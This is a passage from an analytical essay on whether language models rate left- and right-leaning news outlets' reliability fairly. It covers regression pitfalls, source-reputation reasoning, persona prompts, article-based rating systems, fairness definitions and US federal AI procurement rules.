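where r is the correlation between leaning and the measured trustworthiness, here −0.48. With λ at 0.7, the leaning effect would be about 0.3 times the size of the trustworthiness effect. The actual ratios were about 0.4 for Gemini, 0.8 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. Noise could therefore account for most of Gemini's leaning effect, but only about a third of Llama's and Qwen's. To explain all of the effect in those two models, about half of the variation in Ad Fontes's scores would have to be noise. This is a rough calculation, since it treats Peterson's regression as linear, leaves out the control for extremity and ignores the uncertainty in his coefficients. Still, it suggests that noise alone is not a comfortable explanation for Llama or Qwen.

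### How a biased control can hide one

Controlling for a variable can also hide a real penalty. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses the Duke Power Company, which in 1955 began to require a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded most of the company's Black employees, and the US Supreme Court ruled it illegal in 1971 because it had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shown a smaller racial gap in promotions, because it would have treated the effect of an unfair requirement as a legitimate difference between employees.

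An expert rating can work like the diploma. Suppose experts unfairly take 5 points off right-leaning outlets, and a model does exactly the same:

| Outlet | True accuracy | Expert rating | Model rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Right-leaning | 70 | 65 | 65 |

A regression that controls for the expert rating treats these outlets as equals and shows no effect of leaning, even though the right-leaning outlet is more accurate and has lost 5 points for its politics. A fair model would rate that outlet 70, but the same regression would make that model look biased toward the right.

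Expert ratings can be biased against right-leaning outlets even if the experts don't dislike conservatives. If a rating system deducts points for a missing staff page, and staff pages are rarer on the right but unrelated to accuracy, right-leaning outlets will lose points for something unrelated to accuracy. The concern with Peterson's study is that Ad Fontes's trustworthiness score reflects more than accuracy. Ad Fontes gives low scores for unfair persuasion as well as for falsehoods, so a model that marked down one-sided articles would seem to be responding to trustworthiness.

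Noise in the control variable therefore makes the penalty on right-leaning outlets look larger than it is, while a bias that experts and models share hides some or all of it. Both may be present in the same data, and a regression can't show which effect is larger.

Jung and colleagues propose a remedy for cases where the outcome can be measured. They studied 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon from all the information on record. Among people with the same estimated chance, the police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people, and the difference was substantially larger than in an ordinary regression. The method works because the police recorded whether each search found a weapon. Using it for news would require a record of which articles turned out to be false, and expert ratings are a poor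 substitute for one.

Even with such a record, comparing the accuracy of the outlets a model accepts could wrongly suggest a double standard. The economist Gary Becker proposed looking for double standards in the results of decisions. If the right-leaning outlets a model accepts are more accurate than the left-leaning ones it accepts, his test would suggest that right-leaning outlets face a stricter standard. But suppose the model accepts any outlet if at least 90% of its articles are accurate. If left-leaning outlets are either 95% or 50% accurate, and right-leaning ones either 99% or 50%, the accepted right-leaning outlets will be more accurate even though the model applied the same cutoff to both sides.

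### Do models lean left because they follow experts?

Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models look left-leaning because they agree with experts, and their published correlations allow a rough check of this. If a model resembled Democrats only because it followed the experts, its correlation with Democrats should roughly equal its correlation with the experts multiplied by the experts' correlation with Democrats. The same goes for Republicans.

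| Model | Democrats, expected | Democrats, actual | Republicans, expected | Republicans, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.60 | 0.43 | −0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.38 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.58 | 0.44 | −0.38 | −0.01 |

If the models had a Democratic preference of their own, their correlations with Democrats should be higher than expected. All three are lower, which supports the researchers' argument. The evidence is modest, though, because it covers only 27 American outlets. The models also rated the outlets on one scale for the comparison with the public and another for the comparison with experts, which may have pushed all the correlations toward zero.

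The German results offer a little more support. When rating the credibility of German outlets, Llama agreed slightly more with the liberal right (0.57) than with the liberal left (0.45), which we would not expect from a model that generally preferred the left. But with 20 outlets, a difference that small could easily be chance.

The argument can't explain why seven of the nine models in Yang and Menczer's study favored left-leaning outlets relative to the experts' ratings. It also leaves open whether the experts' ratings are fair. Wenzel Neves and colleagues call the alignment with experts "appropriate", but their data can't show that it is.

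A similar ambiguity arises when developers train models to be truthful. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They trained reward models on popular datasets of true and false statements and found that these models tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. Existing reward models, trained on people's general preferences, showed the same bias, and it was greater in the larger ones.

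Supporters of the accuracy hypothesis could argue that truth and left-leaning views happen to go together in these datasets, while supporters of the leaning hypothesis could argue that the people who built the datasets chose facts that suit the left. The study didn't test ratings of news outlets, but it suggests that training a model to be truthful won't necessarily make it politically neutral.

### When is reputation good evidence?

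*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a newer view, based on probability theory, in which a source's reliability is evidence about whether its reports are true. On this view, an outlet's deserved poor reputation counts against even a well-reported article, though that may seem unfair. Textbooks on reasoning have traditionally treated judging an argument by who makes it as a fallacy.

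In the simplest model, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Suppose an outlet reports a claim that a reader thought only 30% likely. The table shows how likely the reader should then consider the claim, for two outlets with different reputations.

| Initial chance that the outlet is reliable | Belief in the claim after the report | Chance that the outlet is reliable, after the report | Chance that it is reliable, if the claim proves true |
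|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 84% | 95% |
| 50% | 56% | 38% | 67% |

Readers can reasonably find the same report much more convincing when it comes from an outlet with a better reputation. Most readers can't call the witnesses or inspect the documents, so they have to rely partly on the outlet's record. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that models preferred one of two nearly identical articles because of its label, and they may have been reasoning in the same way. Such a preference is justified if the reputation is accurate and the model gives it the right weight.

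The third column shows how this reasoning can go wrong. A surprising report lowers the reader's trust in the outlet before anyone knows whether the report is true. Collins and colleagues found in experiments that people do revise their trust in a source this way. They attributed claims, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, to a nurse or a drug addict.

If a model's training text makes conservative claims seem less likely to be true than they are, accurate conservative reports will look doubtful, and the model will rate the outlets that publish them as less reliable. It will then give their next reports less weight. Checking the claims would restore trust, as the last column shows, but a model that rates outlets from memory doesn't check them. A model could thus underrate right-leaning outlets by using a method that would be sound if its initial estimates were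 accurate.

Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that two people who see the same evidence can move further apart because they began with different views of which sources to trust. This can happen even if neither lets their opinion on the issue affect how they treat the evidence. This makes it harder to treat disagreement between Republicans and experts as proof that either group is irrational. Rini (2017) argues in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* that giving more credence to people on one's own political side isn't always a failure of reasoning. But that defense is harder to apply to a chatbot, which answers people of every party.

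Philosophers discuss a related problem called statistical discrimination. Lever (2016), in *Statistical Discrimination*, defines it as treating individuals differently because of statistical inferences about the groups they belong to, as when insurers charge young drivers more. Lever describes Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's view that there is nothing obviously wrong with using such evidence when more specific evidence is unavailable or too difficult to get. On that view, a model may reasonably rely on the outlet's name when it has only a headline, but doing so is much harder to justify when it has the full article, its sources and a search tool.

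How the model uses an outlet's reputation also matters. If 85% of an outlet's articles are accurate, compared with 95% of a rival's, it makes sense to check the first outlet's articles more carefully. But refusing to use any of them would discard 85 accurate articles for every 15 inaccurate ones.

Judging an outlet by its political side is harder to defend than judging an article by its outlet. An outlet chooses what it publishes and can earn a better reputation, but it can't control what other right-leaning outlets publish. Yet using leaning can make ratings more accurate on average. Suppose the true averages are 0.75 for left-leaning outlets and 0.55 for right-leaning ones, as in the earlier invented example, and a rater's evidence about each outlet is noisy but right on average. The rater weights that evidence equally with an average, either for the outlet's political side or for all outlets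 (0.65).

| What the rater uses | Left-leaning outlet with true accuracy of 0.65 | Right-leaning outlet with true accuracy of 0.65 | Average error, left | Average error, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The side's average | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| The average of all outlets | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

A rater who takes political leaning into account gets both sides right on average, but rates two equally accurate outlets differently if one leans left and the other right. Ignoring leaning removes that difference, but it underrates the left and overrates the right on average. A rater with incomplete evidence can't avoid both problems. People who disagree about which one counts as "bias" may disagree about whether a model is biased even when they agree on all the facts. Better evidence about each outlet reduces the conflict because the rater can rely less on averages.

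### The case that the ratings track accuracy

Defenders of the ratings can point out that nobody has a good reason to expect left- and right-leaning outlets to have equal average ratings. Experts rate right-leaning outlets lower. Balanced panels of ordinary people, and even all-Republican panels, found that conservatives shared more links to low-quality sites. If the two groups of outlets differ in accuracy, a model could give them equal average ratings only by overrating one or underrating the other.

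Those who think the ratings track accuracy can add that the apparent effect of leaning shrinks when researchers account for reliability. In Peterson's study, the effect was not statistically significant for three of six models, and a noisy measure of reliability would have exaggerated it in the others. In the study by Wenzel Neves and colleagues, the models' ratings closely followed the experts' and did not lean further toward Democrats' views. The models learned from published text, but this is no objection to their ratings, because most people learn which newspapers to trust the same way.

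The weakest point in the argument that the lower ratings track accuracy is that models favor left-leaning outlets more than experts do. A model that simply followed accuracy as the experts measure it shouldn't do this, except through differences in how it uses the rating scale. For the models in Yang and Menczer's study, those differences would more likely have hidden a penalty against right-leaning outlets than created one.

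### The case that the ratings are biased

Critics can point out that Yang and Menczer measured that gap against the ratings of experts whom many conservatives already consider unfair. If those experts are also slanted against right-leaning outlets, the full penalty is larger. In Peterson's data, leaning mattered about as much as trustworthiness for Qwen, and noise is unlikely to explain all of that effect. Peterson also measured trustworthiness by a professional rater's opinion, so the regression may understate the penalty in all six models.

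The critics also have a plausible account of how the bias arises. If models learned from text that treats conservative claims as surprising or disreputable, they would rate the outlets that publish those claims as less reliable, including careful ones. Checking a second chatbot would give users little protection, because models from different companies learned from similar text. A popular model with this bias could affect what millions of people read.

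This case assumes that right-leaning outlets are more accurate than both experts and models judge them to be, which critics have yet to establish. Without that assumption, the ratings alone can't show whether the models are too harsh or the experts are too lenient. For example, professional raters may hesitate to fail a large conservative outlet that will complain publicly or sue. A model that learned from fact-checks and court records might then be closer to the truth.

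## Can the gap be reduced without losing accuracy?

The gap can probably be reduced at least a little without losing accuracy. When Yang and Menczer asked models to rate outlets in the role of a political independent, the models favored left-leaning outlets less than they did by default and agreed slightly more with experts. Telling models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets had very little effect. Rating outlets by their articles works much better than relying on reputation, but the studies that tried it don't report whether it narrows the political gap.

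### Political roles

When Yang and Menczer gave the models a Republican role, all nine favored right-leaning outlets relative to the experts' ratings. In a Democratic role, all but o1-mini favored left-leaning ones. In an independent role, four models still significantly favored the left, compared with seven by default. The other five showed no significant gap, though some may have one too small for the test to detect.

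The models' default ratings were closest to the ones they gave as independents and furthest from the ones they gave as Republicans. So by default, the models rate outlets more like an independent who leans slightly left than like a committed Democrat.

The researchers also averaged the ratings from different roles, because Pennycook and Rand had found that averaging Democrats' and Republicans' trust in outlets came close to experts' ratings. They weighted the roles equally to reflect the mix of American voters. The averages usually agreed with experts better than the Democratic or Republican role alone. The independent role agreed best for four models and the average of all three roles for another four, but the two methods differed only marginally. The average takes three prompts per outlet and the independent role takes one, so there is little reason to prefer the average.

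Chatbot users can add a role to a prompt even if they can't retrain the model, but a role adds no information about any outlet. A model that confuses a medical charity with an animal charity will presumably still do so when told to answer as a political independent. Yang and Menczer also see a risk in the roles, because a chatbot that adapts to its users' politics could give a Democrat and a Republican different ratings of the same newspaper.

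### Does less bias mean more accuracy?

Yang and Menczer conclude that reducing political bias could make the ratings more accurate. They compared bias with accuracy, measured by agreement with experts, across all 36 combinations of model and role. Among the combinations that favored the right, more bias went with less agreement (ρ = −0.67, p = 0.02). Among those that favored the left, they found no clear link (ρ = 0.18, p = 0.38). They recorded bias toward the left as a negative number, so the positive correlation also means that more bias went with less agreement, as they expected, but it could easily be due to chance.

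The correlation for the right also rests on only 11 or 12 combinations, judging by the p-value, and nine of those must be the nine models in the Republican role. It therefore mostly shows that the models that changed their ratings most when playing a Republican agreed least with experts. It is weak evidence about the default ratings, which favor the left.

Bias toward the right reduces agreement with experts while bias toward the left doesn't, probably in part because experts rate right-leaning outlets lower on average. In an invented example, half the outlets lean left and half lean right, and experts rate the right-leaning half 0.10 lower. A model's ratings have a correlation of 0.50 with the experts', and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows how the correlation changes if the model adds a bonus to its rating of every outlet on one side.

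| Bonus | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| 0.20 for right-leaning outlets | 0.35 |
| 0.10 for right-leaning outlets | 0.44 |
| None | 0.50 |
| 0.10 for left-leaning outlets | 0.53 |
| 0.20 for left-leaning outlets | 0.53 |

Adding points to right-leaning outlets' scores quickly lowers the correlation with expert ratings, while adding points to left-leaning outlets' scores slightly raises it. An outlet's political side helps predict differences in reliability that the model's score misses, so a model can score equally reliable outlets differently by side and still agree better with experts. Removing a bias toward the left could therefore slightly reduce agreement, and a small drop wouldn't prove that the correction was a mistake.

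The independent role is the better evidence for Yang and Menczer's claim, because every model's ratings agreed more closely with the experts' ratings in that role than under the default prompt. This shows that the gap can shrink while agreement improves, but not that the smaller gap caused the improvement, since the role may have changed the ratings in other ways.

### Telling models not to be biased

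A more obvious approach is to tell the model to be fair. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tested this by asking models to choose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event, with instructions to focus on the quality of the article and not be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources." The instruction had little effect, and it sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

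Models can follow other instructions about how to choose. In another test, the same researchers asked models to choose between sellers of a product on Amazon. Telling GPT-4.1 Nano to focus on price raised the share of times it chose the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%, and telling it to focus on delivery time raised the share for the faster seller from 54% to 69%. The researchers distinguish between steering a model toward something, which worked, and asking it to disregard its own preferences, which didn't. The price is also visible in the prompt, whereas a model may not be able to tell how much an outlet's name has affected its choice.

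However, the instruction about news also defined quality as giving a well-rounded view and backing up claims with evidence. That definition could count against right-leaning articles if they were more opinionated, whatever names they carried. Giving the same instruction with the names hidden would separate the effect of the definition from any effect of the names.

Hiding outlets' names is a more reliable way to stop a model from using them, but it also prevents the model from considering each outlet's record and doesn't remove any preference that comes from the text itself.

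### Breaking the rating into questions

*Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* put 18 narrower questions about each outlet to GPT-3.5 instead of asking for a single rating. Seven were about the outlet's attitude to people and countries, such as whether it was pro-Trump. Five were about its position on topics such as abortion and gun control, and six were about its factual reporting. A classifier trained on MBFC's labels then turned the answers into one of three levels of factual reporting.

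This method got 80.6% of outlets right, but accuracy alone can be misleading because MBFC rates 57% of the outlets "high". The last column of the table averages the share of correct answers across the three levels, so each level counts equally.

| Method | Accuracy | Average across the three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "high" | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5, given the name | 51% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B, given the name | 57% | 61% |
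| Llama 3 70B, given the name and five articles | 68% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5's answers to 18 questions, with a classifier | 81% | 74% |

By this measure, the questions still do best, but by a smaller margin. The comparison also favors them, because the classifier was trained on MBFC's labels and the other methods were not. The test with articles used a separate, evenly balanced sample of 100 outlets.

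The researchers took criteria directly from fact-checkers only when predicting political leaning. They gave GPT-3.5 the definitions of left and right that MBFC uses in 16 policy areas, such as taxes and health care, and the best classifier was 93.5% accurate.

This method probably wouldn't reduce the political gap much. GPT-3.5 still answers from memory, so the method divides an outlet's reputation into parts without checking any of them. Of the 18 answers, 12 are about politics. If the classifier for factual reporting receives all 18, as the description suggests, it could learn that pro-Trump outlets tend to get low marks from MBFC and mark down a careful outlet for supporting Trump. The researchers don't report how often the method misjudged factual reporting for outlets on each political side.

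### Rating the articles

Eldifrawi and colleagues replaced memory with evidence more fully. Their system, which rates sites by checking their articles with the names hidden, uses this formula to give newer articles more weight:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

An article from 2025 gets a weight of 1 if it is the site's newest, while one from 2016 gets 0.1. On a site with one article from 2025 and four from 2016, the newest would make up 71% of the rating. The system once misjudged such an article on the site act.tv, and so rated the site high instead of medium. Overall, though, the weighting raised the share of sites on which the system matched MBFC's credibility level from 83% to 88%.

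By the researchers' measure, the share of accurate articles accounted for 57% of the classifier's decisions and the share free of propaganda for 29%. The share of politically biased articles accounted for only 4%, and the system recorded only whether an article was biased, not whether it leaned left or right. An outlet's political side therefore has less room to affect its rating than when a model rates outlets by name. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 only the web address of the Bluegrass Institute, a free-market think tank in Kentucky that MBFC rates high, the model rated the site low and cited its "clear ideological bias".

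Politics could still affect the ratings through the individual checks, which Llama 3.3 carries out. The list of propaganda techniques includes "flag-waving", or linking a position to patriotism, which may be more common in conservative writing, and appeals to fear, which either side might use more, depending on the topic. The accuracy check depends partly on which sites Google finds. The classifier also learned to reproduce MBFC's credibility levels, which penalize partisan outlets on both sides.

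Eldifrawi and colleagues don't break down their results by political leaning either, though they could, since they collected MBFC's leaning labels for all 300 sites. If the system rated right-leaning sites too low more often than left-leaning ones at the same MBFC level, hiding the names would not have been enough.

### Giving models the experts' ratings

Yang and Menczer suggest that search engines could give the model each source's expert rating along with the text they retrieve. They didn't test this, but it could reduce the gap between the model's ratings and experts' ratings. For example, if a model originally rates right-leaning outlets 0.05 lower than experts do, and its final rating is 80% the supplied rating and 20% its own original rating, the gap shrinks to 0.01.

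A supplied rating would also make the model harder to manipulate. Yang and Menczer warn that someone could create fake websites that review news sources, in the hope that models learn from them. An operator can also update a supplied rating as soon as an outlet improves, without waiting for a new model.

Some evidence suggests that models would use the information well. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that models need carefully selected background material to check political claims reliably, even if they can reason and search the web. But that study tested individual claims, and models can respond inconsistently to facts about a source. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, models often reacted differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave the year it was founded or the number of years since. They were more consistent with a citation score for academic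 journals, always favoring higher scores. A reliability score out of 100 resembles the citation score, so models might handle it well too.

This method would pass on any bias in the experts' ratings. It would also require choosing a rater, which is a political decision now that NewsGuard is in a dispute with the Federal Trade Commission.

### What would a fair rating look like?

Each of these methods needs a target, and people who want to reduce the gap may have different ones in mind. They might want left- and right-leaning outlets to get the same average rating, or the model to make mistakes equally often on both sides. Or they might want equally accurate outlets to have the same chance of a good rating, whatever their politics.

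These targets conflict if the two sides differ in accuracy. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model accepts or rejects 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning outlets. Its decision depends only on how far an outlet is above or below a standard of accuracy, so it meets the third target.

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Far above the standard (all accepted) | 40 | 10 |
| Just above (80% accepted) | 40 | 40 |
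| Just below (20% accepted) | 20 | 25 |
| Far below (none accepted) | 0 | 25 |
| **Total accepted** | 76 | 47 |
| **Good outlets wrongly rejected** | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| **Bad outlets wrongly accepted** | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The model does not use outlets' politics, but it misses both of the other targets. It accepts far more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones, and its mistakes favor left-leaning outlets at the expense of right-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues found the same pattern of mistakes in real models.

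To make the error rates on the right match those on the left, the model would have to accept 40% of the right-leaning outlets just below the standard, compared with 20% of equally accurate left-leaning ones. It would still accept only 55 right-leaning outlets. To equalize the totals at 76, it would have to accept at least 26 bad right-leaning outlets, because only 50 are good. It could instead equalize them at 47, but it would then have to reject at least 33 good left-leaning outlets.

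Better evidence would resolve part of the conflict. A model with perfect information about each outlet's accuracy would make no mistakes and would treat equally accurate outlets alike. It would still accept 80 left-leaning outlets and 50 right-leaning ones. For the model to accept equal numbers without misjudging any outlets, the outlets' actual accuracy would have to change.

The third target seems best for a reliability rating, because it lets an outlet earn a better rating by becoming more accurate, on the same terms as outlets on the other side. But it gives readers a slightly weaker guarantee about accepted right-leaning outlets, 11% of which are bad in the example, compared with 5% of accepted left-leaning ones. The target is also hard to apply, because it requires a measure of accuracy that both sides trust. Equal averages don't require one, which may be part of why they appeal to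 people who distrust the experts.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists political biases for judging models' answers, and two of them resemble unfair ways of rating news outlets. One is using labels to make one side's sources seem more credible, such as "the respected analyst" for an ally and "the partisan blogger" for an opponent. A model that marks down a careful conservative outlet for its politics makes a similar mistake. The other is false balance, or presenting a fringe view as equal to a consensus, which is similar to raising a poor outlet's rating to even out the averages.

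A chatbot can also offer users a range of views without changing any ratings. It could exclude outlets that fall below a standard of accuracy, then choose from the remaining outlets on both sides. In the example, even 47 accepted right-leaning outlets would be plenty to choose from.

### What the US government requires

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two principles for the language models the US government buys. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

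*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the head of the White House budget office, tells agencies to write these principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Vendors must provide documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies should be able to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It doesn't regulate the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

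Departments have since put the memo into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its own purchases in May. Under a Pentagon memo of October 20, compliance is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the contract language to the risk, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the same guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that seems to break the rules.

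None of this covers how a model should weigh news outlets. Vought's memo mentions citations only as a product feature that agencies may ask about. It also lets agencies ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Such a test could miss a preference for certain sources, because a model might answer a liberal and a conservative question equally politely while citing the same few newspapers for both.

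The neutrality rule covers what developers do "intentionally," so a gap that a model picked up from its training data would probably not break it. But a developer who raised every right-leaning outlet's rating to close the gap would be making a deliberate political adjustment, which might break the rule unless users could see it. Giving the model a named rater's scores and showing them to users would be easier to defend. The truth-seeking principle may apply more directly, because a model that invents a description of an obscure website and then rates the site isn't acknowledging uncertainty.
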